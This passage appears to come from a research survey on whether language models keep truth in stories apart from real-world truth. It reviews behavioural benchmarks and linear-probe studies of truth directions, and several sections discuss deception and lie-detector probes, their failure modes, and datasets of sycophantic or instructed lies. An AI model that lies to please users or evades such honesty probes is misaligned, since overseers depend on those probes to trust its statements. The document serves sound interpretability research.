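Other researchers treat the hidden variable in the sum as a speaker. In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) imagines an encyclopedia whose authors disagree. Some believe the statements in set A, some believe those in set B, and some believe everything in both, including the contradictions. Each article has one author, who is not named. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 such articles of ten statements each. A linear probe identified the author's type with 98% accuracy from the activations at the fifth token. When he started the network from its average state for A-type articles, 89% of its output was A-type.

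Andreas concludes that there is no reason to expect a model trained on conflicting authors to have beliefs of its own. Beliefs belong to the authors and characters it is modelling at the time. On this view, a truth direction would track what the current speaker believes, which in a story told straight is in-frame truth. But his network couldn't have had a world-truth marker, because nothing in its encyclopedia makes A truer than B. Real text does contain such asymmetries, and one of his GPT-3 examples draws on them. The prompt introduces Pat, who has never seen a bowling ball and a leaf dropped in a vacuum. In GPT-3's continuation, Pat predicts that the ball will land first, followed by a correction and the right physics.

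Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, go further and describe a chatbot as "role-play all the way down". It answers "Paris" when asked for the capital of France because a knowledgeable assistant would say so. They compare it to a player of twenty questions who never picks an object and only keeps each answer consistent with the earlier ones. If a chatbot plays the game and the user regenerates its final answer, it may name a different object. Similarly, they argue, a model maintains a spread of possible characters that the conversation narrows, much like P(f given context).

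This is a claim about behaviour, and Shanahan and colleagues take no position on whether the characters are represented inside the network. Their account therefore predicts that a model will answer conflict cases in character, but not what a probe will find. A world-truth direction is also compatible with denying that the model has beliefs, since many different characters rely on the same facts.

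Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) propose in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* that models internally group speakers who tend to be right about the same things into a truthful "persona", infer the persona from the context, and answer accordingly. They tested this on Alpaca, an early chat model, using TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. A probe given only the model's activations on a question could partly predict whether the answer would be truthful, with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy) of about 65%. Further training on truthful answers raised truthfulness on unrelated questions from 39% to 74%. Training on ordinary trivia did not help, which suggests that the model had learned something more general than the format of the answers.

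A controlled test used invented operators with two meanings each, so that "3 op 2" might be 5 or 1, and arbitrarily called one meaning true. Small transformers were trained on equations written by several named agents. When some agents were reliably right across operators and others reliably wrong, the models extended this pattern to an operator that they had never seen certain agents use. When each agent was right about a different set of operators, the models did not generalize this way, and they gave mostly false answers on the new operator even for the most truthful agent.

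The model also seemed to have both answers available before it gave one. At the equals sign, a probe could recover the true answer at least 92% of the time and the false answer at least 79% of the time, whichever kind of agent was speaking. Control probes for an unrelated operation were right at most 48% of the time. This is good evidence that a network can hold two incompatible answers and select one by speaker. But the researchers chose which meaning to call true, so the result shows only that models can learn which speakers go together, and a sect whose members all held the same false beliefs would form a persona too.

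Novelists don't agree with one another in that way. One writes that people live inside the sun, another that the moon is made of cheese. But they share a way of writing, so a persona signal might mark a whole novel as nonfactual, including its correct geography.

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) compares a language model to an author, and the assistant to one of the author's characters, which post-training selects and refines. In their example, a character says that water boils at 50°C. The author may have written the mistake on purpose or may not know any better. Writing it on purpose requires knowing the right answer, so on this account a model could represent what is true in the world as well as what the character believes. The account also suggests that the result for a conflict case could depend on the speaker. The narrator of the sun story would treat "people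 live inside the sun" as true, but the assistant would not if asked about the real sun straight afterwards. Marks and colleagues say they are unsure how fully this account describes assistants.

### What each account predicts for conflict cases

The table reuses three of the statements about the sun, now in the narrator's voice just after the story. It shows the expected result for each statement if the direction tracks the property in the left-hand column.

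| What the direction tracks | The sun is a star | People live inside the sun | Nobody lives inside the sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with memorized facts (Ravfogel and colleagues, one reading) | true | false | true |
| Being in a run of false statements (Ravfogel and colleagues, the other reading) | false | false | false |
| What the current speaker believes (Andreas) | true | true | false |
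| Whether the speaker is the factual type (Joshi and colleagues) | false | false | false |

Two rows are "false" throughout because they assume that the model treats the story as a series of falsehoods, or its narrator as an unfactual speaker. If the model treats both as reliable, these rows become "true" throughout. Either way, the signal applies to the whole text and doesn't distinguish between the statements in it.

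"The sun is a star" is worth testing even though it isn't a conflict case, because it can expose a signal that only reflects the kind of text. An experimenter who tested only "people live inside the sun" and got "false" could easily report a world-truth direction when the probe had merely detected that the passage was fiction.

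## Behavioural tests: do models keep story and world apart in their answers?

The simplest way to find out whether a model keeps story and world apart is to ask it questions. After processing the sun story, a model can make two errors. It may apply facts about the real world to the story and say that nobody in it lives inside the sun, or it may apply the story to the real world and tell a student that the real sun is inhabited. Researchers have found models making both errors, though the clearest examples come from models that are now several years old.

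Using world knowledge to answer a question about a story is a leak only when the story contradicts that knowledge. *Finding Flawed Fictions* (2025), which tests whether models notice plot holes, follows Lewis in letting readers of the Holmes stories use a real map to find the distance from Baker Street to Paddington Station.

### Fiction given as fact

The best-known examples of models presenting fiction as fact come from *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), the 817-question test that Joshi and colleagues used. It counts a claim as true only if it is literally true of the real world. Astrologers' beliefs about Libras count as false, and so does a detail from a story if the answer presents it as fact.

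When asked what rules all artificial intelligences currently follow, GPT-3 named the Three Laws of Robotics, which Isaac Asimov invented for his stories. When asked for a reasonable defence against a suspected vampire "in real life", it recommended inviting the vampire in and staking it.

Lin and colleagues also changed one to three words in some questions to turn them into ordinary questions. GPT-3 answered that broomsticks are for flying but mops are for cleaning floors, and that a monkey's paw grants wishes but a monkey's tail is for balance. It evidently knew something about cleaning tools and monkeys. But "monkey's paw" is the title of a well-known horror story, so the phrase is a clue that the text is about fiction, and a good predictor of web text would give the story's answer. Larger models generally did worse on the original questions and better on the altered ones, which also suggests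 that they had learned the false answers from their training text.

The scores don't measure how often models present fiction as fact. Fiction is only one of 38 categories, and 437 of the questions are those left after Lin and colleagues discarded any that GPT-3 consistently got right. A prompt that told GPT-3 to treat each question as about the real world, and to decline to comment unless certain, raised its truthful answers from 20% to 58%. But answers that were both truthful and informative rose only from 18% to 21%, so most of the gain came from not answering.

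The wording of a question can also change whether a model answers according to the story or the real world. Khatun and Brown (2023), in *Reliability Check*, gave a later version of GPT-3 a set of 1,268 statements, 88 of them about fictional characters, urban legends and the like. When they added "Is this true?", the model's answers disagreed with the answer key on 21 of the 87 fiction statements the key covered. When they added "Is this true in the real world?" instead, the number fell to 5. For example, the model agreed that hobbits live in Middle Earth, but not when the question specified the real world.

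Agreeing about the hobbits is hardly a mistake, since most people would assume the question was about Tolkien. The fall from 21 to 5 is therefore better evidence that the model could answer about either the story or the real world than that it confused the two. The added words may also have made the model more sceptical in general, because its errors on well-known facts rose from 7 to 16 out of 164. But general scepticism should also have reduced its errors on popular misconceptions, which barely changed, from 29 to 28 out of 98.

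### A fixed world to write fiction from

An author who changes some facts about the world has to keep the others fixed. In *Assessing Language Models' Worldview for Fiction Generation*, Khatun and Brown (2024) asked whether models have a fixed state of the world to start from. They gave nine models 885 statements, made up of 142 facts, 263 conspiracy theories, 173 controversies, 102 misconceptions, 122 stereotypes and 83 pieces of fiction. They asked about each statement in five ways. Two were "Is this true?" and "Is this true in the real world?", and a third appealed to somebody who prefers well-reasoned arguments. In the other two, the user said they believed the statement was true, or that it was false, and asked whether they were right.

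Automatic scoring was unreliable, so Khatun and Brown read the answers themselves and reported general trends rather than percentages. No model was fully consistent, and only GPT-4 Turbo and zephyr-7b-alpha, a small open model, seemed fairly stable. GPT-3 tended to agree with the user whichever side they took.

Khatun and Brown expected the same answer whether or not the question mentioned the real world. That is the wrong standard for fiction, because a model that said yes to a claim about hobbits, but no when the question added "in the real world", would count as inconsistent even though it had kept story and world apart. Their own 2023 study had added that phrase to get a different answer about fiction. Most of the inconsistencies they found concerned controversies and misconceptions, so these results mainly show how easily wording swayed models on disputed claims.

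Khatun and Brown also had four of the models write stories in which a given statement was true. For fictional statements such as "Unicorns exist", the usual plot began in a world where nobody believed in unicorns, until somebody found one. They report that no story made its statement true from the start, although one story they print, about Navajo skin-walkers, does. The usual plot may be a mild case of real-world facts carrying over into the story, but it is also very common. All nine models date from 2023 or earlier, so the results are mostly of historical interest.

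A newer test, *What About the Scene with the Hitler Reference?* (2025), treats 1,000 films and 1,000 novels as closed worlds with their own facts, and checks whether a model's answers about them stay consistent when a user nudges it. Some of these worlds contradict history, like *The Man in the High Castle*, in which Germany wins the Second World War. But most novels and films change few public facts, and wrong answers about a plot may only reflect poor recall.

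### Reasoning from a false premise

A supposition makes a cleaner test because the experimenter can choose which fact to change. Li, Yu and Ettinger (2023), in *Counterfactual reasoning*, gave five models prompts such as "If cats were vegetarians, people would love them. Families would feed cats with", and compared the probabilities of "cabbages" and "fish". In another version, the second sentence began "In reality", which makes "fish" the right answer. The table shows how often, over more than 10,000 machine-generated items, each model gave the cabbage-type ending the higher probability.

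| Model | After the supposition (ideal: 100%) | Supposition, then "In reality" (ideal: 0%) | No context | After "Because cats are carnivores" (ideal: 0%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 71.3 | 28.0 | 14.7 | 2.5 |
| MPNet | 66.9 | 58.1 | 36.6 | 15.6 |
| RoBERTa | 61.4 | 57.3 | 47.2 | 26.5 |
| GPT-2 | 53.7 | 51.9 | 31.5 | 29.5 |
| BERT | 34.2 | 39.4 | 35.2 | 14.3 |

GPT-3's row shows both kinds of leak. The real-world ending was more probable in 28.7% of the suppositions, and the supposed ending was still more probable in 28.0% of cases after "In reality". Not all of the 28.0% is a leak, because the supposed ending was more probable in 14.7% of cases with no context. "In reality" hardly changed the other four models' results. These models seem to have raised the probability of "cabbages" because "vegetarians" was nearby, so a test without the "In reality" condition would have overstated how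 well they separate supposition from reality. Even GPT-3 did much worse on a small set of sentences from a psychology experiment, where the share of cases favouring the supposed ending fell only from 68.8% to 56.2% after "In reality".

Li and colleagues also found that models more readily overrode facts they had learned better. This fits the idea that a model needs world knowledge to answer within a fictional or hypothetical frame, but the training text may also contain more suppositions about those facts.

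Longer chains of reasoning are harder. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, rewrote the premises of 81 logic problems to contradict common sense, and GPT-4's accuracy fell from 98.8% to 82.7%. It correctly identified the premise it was supposed to assume in 97.4% of cases, so it had mostly understood the supposition. In a chess task, they swapped the starting positions of the knights and bishops and asked whether short openings were legal. GPT-4 named the new positions perfectly, but its accuracy on the openings fell from 87.8% to 53.6%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing.

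A drop in accuracy isn't necessarily a leak, because a model may have had less practice with the unusual version. GPT-4 got 98.2% of two-digit sums right in ordinary base 10 and 38.6% in base 9, but 16 worked examples raised its base-9 accuracy to 88.4%. A further analysis of the original logic problems gives better evidence of a leak. Wu and colleagues found that models did better when the correct answer matched what they took to be the real-world truth of the conclusion, which should not affect whether the conclusion follows from the premises.

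More recent models show the same effect. *Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond* (Joishy, Balappanawar and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models released between May 2024 and April 2025 on six sets of reasoning problems, such as whether "some cats are dogs" follows from "all cats are dogs". The prompts told the models to ignore whether the premises were true, but average accuracy was 72% when the conclusion fitted the facts and 58% when it didn't. On one of the sets, the researchers also replaced the nouns with random strings such as "nsjf". Accuracy then fell between the scores for factual and conflicting content, so known facts raised accuracy when they agreed with the logic and lowered it when they didn't.

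Joishy and colleagues then asked each model, in one conversation, first whether the conclusion was factually correct and then whether it followed from the premises. This halved the gap from 14 points to 7. On one set of syllogisms, GPT-4o's overall accuracy rose from 86.8% to 99.7%. A model that calls a statement false and then correctly derives it from false premises has used both kinds of truth in the same conversation. Models have become much better at reasoning since these tests, so the original gap is probably a poor guide to how models of late 2026 perform.

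It isn't clear how best to remove the gap by training. Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025), in *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, found that models often relied entirely on stored knowledge when a problem required them to combine it with a supposition. Simple finetuning did not reliably fix this and often damaged the stored knowledge, so training a model to reason better from suppositions may make it less accurate about the world. *Better Think Thrice* (2026) attributes failures on counterfactual questions to training that mostly covers the factual case, which is plausible but hard to check without counting the suppositions in the training data.

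### Passages that contradict the facts

Other tests put the false claim in a passage and require the model to answer from it. The standard method, from *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (2021), takes a question with a known answer and replaces that answer throughout the passage with another name. If the model still gives the original answer, it has used its memory instead of the passage. *DisentQA* (2022) made 30,653 training examples this way, replacing each answer with another of the same type, to train models to keep the two sources apart.

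The results depend on the set-up. *Desiderata for the Context Use of Question Answering Systems* (2024), a review, concludes that systems rely too much on stored knowledge. But *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) found that models rarely answered from memory when given several retrieved passages, although stored knowledge still had a subtle influence. It also found some very odd substitutions, including one that changed the answer to a question about which team the Lions played on Thanksgiving to "Heartbreak Hotel". A model that ignores such a passage may be behaving sensibly.

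FaithEval, a 2024 benchmark, includes passages that contradict common sense, for example by describing wood as magnetic. According to *HalluLens* (2025), models often gave the common-sense answer instead of the passage's. *aiXamine* (2025), which uses the same benchmark, counts only the passage's answer as correct. This scoring suits a system that has to report what a document says, but it makes the benchmark weak evidence about fiction. A passage about magnetic wood that reads like a textbook makes a false claim about the world rather than setting up a story, so a reader who knows better has good reason to reject it.

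Most of these questions can also be answered by copying a name from the passage. *Context-DPO* (2024) includes some that take several steps of reasoning, at least one of which uses an altered fact. These are closer to the question of whether somebody inside the sun has a liver, because the model has to work out what else would be true if the passage were true.

### Why answers don't reveal the representation

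A model that passes all these tests will answer that people live inside the sun in the story and that nobody does in reality. This shows that it can use both kinds of truth, but not how it represents them. A model whose only truth direction tracks the real world could copy the story's answer from the text. One whose truth direction follows the current frame could switch frames when it reaches the words "in reality". Two separate truth directions could also produce these answers, as could a selection mechanism like the one Steele and colleagues found.

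A question about the real world is part of the text that the model processes, so asking it may create the frame that the experimenter wants to detect. Joishy and colleagues found that their method stopped helping when they put the factual and logical questions into a single prompt. This could happen because the model has to switch between frames, or because it skips the factual question when it can go straight to the logical one.

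Wrong answers are just as ambiguous. GPT-3 may have recommended staking the vampire because its activations didn't represent vampires as unreal, or because they did but the horror-story answer was still the more probable text. If a model gives false answers after a long role-play or after finetuning on false documents, we also can't tell from the answers alone whether it still represents them as false.

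## Probing studies: do fictional truths and real ones share a direction?

A model's answers don't show how it represents the truth of a story, so researchers look at its activations. Some fit a probe to ordinary facts and find that it also separates true from false statements about fiction almost perfectly. But the fictional statements in the main study contradict almost no real-world facts, so this result doesn't show whether the probe detects truth in the story or truth in the real world.

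### Probes that carry over to fiction

Ying and colleagues compared five types of statement. Definitional statements are true by definition ("A triangle has three sides"), empirical ones report facts about the world, logical ones follow by inference, fictional ones hold in well-known stories, and ethical ones judge whether an action was wrong. For every type except the ethical one, Gemini-3-Pro wrote true statements and then made false versions by adding "not", changing a quantity or substituting wrong information. "Peter Pan can fly" became "Peter Pan cannot fly", Marty McFly travelled to the year 3000 instead of 1955, and Captain America's real name became Tony Stark. After removing poor examples by hand, the researchers had about 600 true and 600 false statements for each of these four types. They took 4,000 short ethical examples from an existing dataset.

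The researchers presented each factual or fictional statement as the assistant's reply to "Please tell me a fact." They averaged the activations over the reply's tokens at layer 33 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B, which gave 8,192 numbers per statement. They then fitted probes by logistic regression, which finds the weights on those numbers that best predict the labels.

The probes all scored above 0.95 on new statements of the type they were fitted to. Probes fitted to any one of the five types also worked well on the other four. For example, a probe fitted to definitions scored 0.99 on empirical facts. The pattern was similar in a much smaller Llama model.

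These results come from favourable conditions, because Ying and colleagues chose the layer and kind of probe that performed best on average across the same five types. The choice of layer can matter a great deal. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, probes fitted to simple facts in layers 4 to 10 scored close to 0 on negated facts, but the same kind of probe worked on both in the middle layers. A failure to transfer at one layer is therefore weak evidence that a model has no shared direction.

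### What counts as true for Frodo

Several kinds of direction would make a probe for facts work on "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor". A direction for truth in the world would work if the model supplies Lewis's unspoken prefix, here "in *The Lord of the Rings*". A direction for truth in the current frame would also work if Frodo's name is enough to change the frame to Middle-earth.

The third is a direction that marks agreement with what texts usually say. In the small model that Ravfogel and colleagues built, a truth direction developed from memorized pairs. Captain America and Steve Rogers are such a pair, and a model could learn it from film reviews without representing that Captain America is fictional.

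"Peter Pan can fly" comes closest to a conflict case, since boys can't fly. *Is This Just Fantasy?* (2025) reports that models have directions separating possible events from impossible and nonsensical ones, and that these directions represent more than how probable the text is. If Ying and colleagues' probes had detected only possibility, they should have scored "Peter Pan cannot fly" higher than "Peter Pan can fly". The probes' good results on fiction make it unlikely that they detected only possibility, although many of the fictional statements, such as the one about Captain America's name, involve nothing impossible.

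The statements are also about stories rather than part of them, and probes can treat the two very differently. In *Is This Lie Detector Really Just a Lie Detector?*, Levy (2024) fitted a probe to Mistral-7B's activations while the model produced statements under instructions to be honest or untruthful. When the model then wrote fiction on request, the probe flagged much of it as dishonest. It also flagged a correct program for printing "do as i say" ten times, but reacted much less to the same program with "hello world". It flagged a subtraction problem when "qubiots" replaced dollars. Levy suggests that the probe detects factual recall rather than honesty. That would fit both results, because stating Captain America's real name requires recalling a fact, while inventing a new superhero does not.

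### When two probes point the same way

Ying and colleagues also wanted to know why some probes transfer better than others. Researchers usually compare two probes by the cosine of the angle between their directions, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. By this measure, most pairs of probes in the study looked almost unrelated, even pairs that transferred very well.

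The problem is that activations vary a lot along some directions and hardly at all along others. In these data, fewer than 100 dimensions of the 8,192 mattered much. Two probes can disagree about all the others without this affecting how they classify anything. The researchers therefore used the Mahalanobis cosine, which gives more weight to directions along which the test data vary:

cos(A, B) = (wₐᵀ Σ w_b) / √((wₐᵀ Σ wₐ)(w_bᵀ Σ w_b))

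Here wₐ and w_b are the two probes' weights, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations, which records how much each number varies and which numbers vary together.

Suppose there are only two dimensions, and the probes have weights (1, 3) and (1, −3). Their ordinary cosine is −0.8, so they seem to point in roughly opposite directions. But if the activations have a standard deviation of 10 in the first dimension and 0.1 in the second, and the two are uncorrelated, the Mahalanobis cosine is about 0.998. The probes give almost the same results because their weights match on the only dimension that varies much.

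Across pairs of datasets, the Mahalanobis cosine accounted for 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred (R² = 0.98), against 56% for the ordinary cosine. This is not very surprising, because the Mahalanobis cosine is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test statements. If one probe classifies those statements almost perfectly, another probe whose scores closely track it will also do well. The measure is useful for checking whether two probes detect the same property, but it doesn't identify that property.

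### Shared directions and separate ones

A probe that transfers well may combine several directions, including some that work only for fiction. To separate them, Ying and colleagues fitted a probe to all their datasets together, removed the component along its direction from every activation, and fitted another probe to what remained. Repeating this gave a series of general directions at right angles to one another. Accuracy along the first ranged from 85% on logical statements to 100% on examples in which a model lies about insider trading.

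They then removed directions shared by smaller groups of datasets, including one of definitional, empirical and fictional statements. Finally, they fitted probes to each dataset separately. The directions these probes found were still accurate on the type of statement they came from but mostly close to chance on the others.

A second method, LEACE, removes a labelled property from the activations so that no linear probe can recover it. The researchers used it to erase truth for one type of statement, then trained new probes on the other types. Each probe still worked perfectly on its own type, but transferred to some types and failed on others. From the pattern of failures, they estimated that most of the information about truth lies in directions shared by three to six datasets.

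This is the best evidence for the spectrum hypothesis, and it suggests that truth in fiction overlaps with ordinary truth but isn't identical to it. But a direction that works only on fictional statements may be tracking something other than truth within stories. Gemini wrote both the true and the false versions, so any habit it had when altering plots could also distinguish the two. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that machine-written statements may contain such clues.

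They next tested whether the directions affect a model's output. They added a multiple of each direction to the activations in a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and gave it 1,024 factual questions. For each question, they compared the log-probability of the correct answer with that of a wrong answer of the same kind, such as another person's name. Directions specific to one dataset raised the difference by 0.05 on average, which increases the odds of the correct answer by about 5%. The general direction lowered it by 0.07. When the model was initially most confident in the correct answer, the changes were about +0.10 and −0.11.

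The effects were small, and they mostly strengthened or weakened answers the model already favoured rather than changing them. The researchers suggest that the general direction may be a mixture that a probe can read but the model doesn't use. All the questions in the steering tests were about the real world, so the results provide little evidence about fiction. Steering along the fictional direction while a model continues a story would be more informative.

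### When true statements count as lies

Ying and colleagues come closest to a conflict case in the set they call expectation-inverted. The user's request begins "Pretend you're a dishonest person", so the user expects a false statement. They label false statements in this set as honest and true ones as lies.

| Request | Reply | True in the world? | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell me a fact | Paris is the capital of France | yes | honest |
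| Tell me a fact | Berlin is the capital of France | no | lie |
| Pretend you're dishonest | Paris is the capital of France | yes | lie |
| Pretend you're dishonest | Berlin is the capital of France | no | honest |

Here the AUROC measures how well a probe ranks "honest" statements above "lies". If a probe fitted to the dishonest set has learned only world truth, it gives false statements high scores because the labels are reversed, so its AUROC on ordinary statements should be close to 0. If it has instead learned whether a reply does what the user asked, its AUROC should be close to 1, because when the user asks for a fact, the true reply is the one that complies.

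The actual score was about 0.28, so the probe ranks an ordinary false statement above a true one 72% of the time. That is well above chance but far below its near-perfect score on new statements from the dishonest set. The probe has apparently learned reversed truth mixed with something else, plausibly compliance with the request.

In the opposite test, probes fitted to ordinary statements scored roughly 0.55 on the difficult sets, including the dishonest one. On the dishonest set, a pure world-truth probe would again score close to 0 and a pure compliance probe close to 1. If ordinary probes pick up both signals, the two could nearly cancel out. The two results, 0.28 and 0.55, can differ because the Mahalanobis cosine depends on the test data, and activations may vary along different directions after the two requests.

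Even a perfect score on this set wouldn't show whether a probe tracks truth in the world or truth within the fiction, because the two agree on every statement. When someone plays a liar who says that Berlin is the capital of France, the statement is false in the game too. The set tests whether a probe tracks truth of either kind rather than the user's expectations.

The researchers' combined probe, fitted to all the datasets together, scored well on both the dishonest set and ordinary statements. To do that, it has to rank "Paris is the capital of France" above the false version after one request and below it after the other. A probe only adds up weighted numbers, so it couldn't reverse the ranking if the activations held just one component for truth and another for the request. The model may represent whether a statement suits the request. Or the probe may combine directions specific to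 each set, since the dishonest set uses different statements. Either way, this general "truth" direction can't simply be a direction for truth in the world.

The other difficult set contains sycophantic lies, where a model abandons its own answer to a science question and gives the one the user prefers. On this set, probes fitted to the definitional, empirical, logical and fictional types scored 0.74 in the base version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama model but 0.62 in the chat version. Results from chat models therefore partly reflect post-training, so base models are a better place to look for effects of fiction in the training text.

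### Separating truth from compliance

Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested the effect of compliance directly, using the same Llama-3.3-70B. They asked sums such as "What is 7+6?", required an answer in square brackets, and compared a correct answer in the wrong format, "(13)", with an incorrect answer in the required format, "[11]". One probe, similar in design to Ying and colleagues' ordinary probes, was fitted to true and false statements about cities and Spanish words, given in reply to a request for a fact. It scored 0.105, so it nearly always ranked the incorrect answer in the required format above the correct one.

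In another test, a points system rewarded wrong answers until the model assigned them much higher probability than right ones. The probe still scored a perfect 1, so it was not simply detecting likely text. This is evidence against the simplest version of the idea that truth probes detect what texts usually say, though a probe could still detect agreement with memorized facts.

The researchers then trained a new probe, adding questions that came with an instruction to answer incorrectly, such as "always answer with No" followed by "Does Oxygen have the symbol O?" They labelled "Yes" honest and "No" dishonest, so following the instruction no longer coincided with honesty. The new probe scored 1 on the test with the brackets. The activations therefore do contain a direction that marks factual correctness when an instruction calls for a wrong answer.

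The new probe also worked on real conflict cases. The researchers told the model to play characters from Harry Potter, Star Trek, *Black Panther*, George Orwell's *1984* and a world in which the Nazis won the war, and ten historical and present-day characters such as a flat-earther. After each instruction, they inserted both the factual answer and the in-character one. The probe ranked the factual answers higher, with an average AUROC of 0.976. Its lowest scores were for the wizard (0.892) and the Star Trek citizen (0.894), and in two other models its lowest-scoring character was also fictional.

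Those lower scores may mean that familiar fiction pulls the model towards the story's answers, but some of the questions are ambiguous. "Is a winged horse a living animal?" could be a question about mythology. The results are still good evidence for a world-truth direction that persists when the model plays a fictional role, at least for short answers. They don't show whether the model also has a direction for truth in the story. A reading that is stable in one context may also not be stable in others. Lampinen and colleagues found that directions can shift greatly over a conversation, whereas in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* prompting a model to play a historical figure hardly changed its truth readings.

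### Fiction as neither true nor false

*Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* gives fiction its own class so that the labels reflect only the real world. The researchers considered this especially important for medical claims. They tested 21 open models on statements about the locations of cities, the uses of drugs and the meanings of words.

The fictional cities came from lists of invented places in books, films, television and games, and had to lie in an identifiable region. The researchers used the most specific region possible, so they placed Quahog, the town in the cartoon *Family Guy*, in Rhode Island rather than the United States. The drugs and diseases came from lists of fictional medicines, toxins and illnesses, and from a spoof medical guide. The words came from Roald Dahl's invented vocabulary ("snozzberry") and from two languages created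 for the screen, Dothraki and Na'vi. The researchers excluded terms that also had a real-world meaning.

For comparison, the researchers needed claims that no model could have encountered. They used a program to generate names from the letter patterns of existing ones, then removed any they found in databases or web searches. This produced statements such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates". One group of synthetic names imitated real names and another imitated fictional ones, to make it less likely that spelling alone explained the results.

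The researchers used a three-class probe from *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025). They first fitted it with real truths on one side and everything else, including fiction, on the other. Then they moved the fictional statements to the true side and fitted it again. A retraction is a real truth that the first probe accepted and the second rejected. If the first accepts 1,000 truths and the second rejects 20 of them, the retraction rate is 2%. They repeated the procedure with the synthetic statements and with random numbers that had the same average and spread as real activations.

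| Moved to the true side | Cities: retractions out of 12,391 | Drugs: out of 12,679 | Words: out of 10,301 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictional statements | 271 | 237 | 528 |
| Synthetic, real-looking names | 97 | 384 | 522 |
| Synthetic, fictional-looking names | 112 | 396 | 586 |
| Random numbers | 241 | 389 | 495 |

The counts are totals across all 21 models. The probe results give little support to the researchers' conclusion that unfamiliar claims generally disrupt models more than familiar fiction does. Compared with synthetic claims, fiction caused fewer retractions for drugs, more for cities, and about the same number for words. Random numbers often caused as many retractions as either. The word "belief" is misleading here, because refitting a probe changes nothing in the model. The low rates show only that a probe can group fiction with real truths and still classify nearly all of the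 real ones as true.

The evidence from prompts is stronger. The researchers put 100 fictional or synthetic statements before a real one and asked whether the real one was true, false or neither. The table shows the median share of true statements that a model called true without the list but not with it.

| Statements in the list | Cities | Words |
|---|---|---|
| Fictional | 27% | 34% |
| Synthetic, real-looking names | 51% | 49% |
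| Synthetic, fictional-looking names | 53% | 67% |

Familiar fiction did less harm in both subjects. A model that recognizes Bikini Bottom may be able to treat the list as fiction and keep it separate from the real question, while the name Norminsk gives it no such clue. However, the researchers counted "neither" as a retraction, and after a hundred meaningless statements a model may choose "neither" because it seems to be the expected kind of answer, without changing how it represents the real city.

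### How the labels shape the result

Ying and colleagues would label "Quahog is in Rhode Island" true, while the stability researchers would label it neither true nor false. A strict reader could call it false, since Rhode Island is a real place and has no such city. A probe would learn something different from each label, and none of the three is clearly wrong.

Ying and colleagues' labels are well suited to finding what real and fictional truths have in common. Their probes never have to separate statements about Frodo from statements about Napoleon, so they may not learn to, even if the model represents the difference clearly. The stability researchers' first probe must instead accept true statements about real cities and reject statements about fictional ones, even those that are true in their story. It accepted 94% of the held-out truths about real cities. The refitted probe, which was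 trained with fictional statements labeled true, still accepted 98% of those. The same activations therefore allow one boundary that groups fictional truths with real ones and another meant to separate them.

Levy tried another labelling, adding pairs in which fictional writing counted as honest and a lie as dishonest. With logistic regression, the probe largely stopped flagging stories and still caught requested lies, but it kept flagging code and reasoning. Simpler probes based on average differences failed on the combined data, apparently because the difference between fiction and lies was much larger than the difference between facts and lies.

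A probe's performance can depend more on the source of its labels than on the statements it is trained on. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, fitted 2,000 deception probes to the same kinds of facts under different pairs of honest and dishonest instructions. The choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in the probes' performance, and the choice of facts only 2.5%. The probes never used the last five tokens of a statement, and in most cases the text before those tokens doesn't settle whether the statement is true. They learned how the model represents an instruction to deceive, which may be why, as Natarajan and colleagues note, such probes often flag harmless fiction and role-play.

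A better test would label each statement twice, once for whether it is true in the world and once for whether it is true in the story, and score the same probe against both sets of labels. It would need many statements whose two labels differ, which alternate history could supply. For example, "Germany won the Second World War" is false in the world but true in *The Man in the High Castle*. Unlike a claim about Frodo, it also contradicts a fact that appears throughout the training text.

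## Experiments that put a model inside a role, a game or a story

Researchers can also create conflict cases by keeping a question fixed and changing the text before it. The true answer stays the same, so any change in a truth probe's reading must come from the context. In the main experiment of this kind, by Lampinen and colleagues at Google DeepMind, a model's truth readings on a topic reversed after conversations in which it played a role, but moved much less after science-fiction stories.

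### One sentence of context

Schouten and colleagues showed in 2024 that truth probes respond to a preceding sentence. They used Llama-2-7B and school science questions, such as when New York has its shortest days, each with an answer for the probe to classify. In the prompt, they put premises before the answer, such as that New York is in the northern hemisphere, and labelled them either correct or incorrect.

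One of their probes was trained only on examples without premises. When the prompt described the premises as correct, this probe gave right answers an average probability of 0.78 and wrong answers 0.24. When the prompt described the same premises as incorrect, the averages moved closer to 0.5, but right answers still scored higher, at 0.59 against 0.41.

However, random characters or unrelated sentences in place of the premises shifted the probe's readings about as much, on average, as the real premises did. Irrelevant text had a little over half the effect of the real premises on probes fitted to examples with premises. Schouten and colleagues also looked for a layer where a probe beat chance while ignoring the premises, as a direction that tracks only truth about the world should, and found none.

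In Llama-2-13B, the researchers then shifted the activations for premises towards the false side of the direction. This lowered the probe's probability for conclusions that followed from those premises by up to about ten percentage points. The model therefore seems to use information along this direction when it reasons from one sentence to the next.

### Opposite day

Lampinen and colleagues tested longer contexts, mainly on Gemma 3 27B, an open chat model from Google. They had a language model write yes-no questions and then rewrite each one to reverse its correct answer, so the set had equal numbers of each answer. They removed ambiguous questions by hand. Some questions were generic, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, and others were about the topic of a particular conversation.

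For each question, the researchers inserted "Yes" or "No" as the assistant's reply and recorded the activations at that word. This let them examine both answers, including the one that Gemma would not have given. They then fitted a logistic regression to 90% of the generic questions, with no other text in front, to find a direction that separates factual answers from nonfactual ones. They summarized the results with a margin score:

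margin = sum over questions of [score of the factual answer − score of the nonfactual answer]

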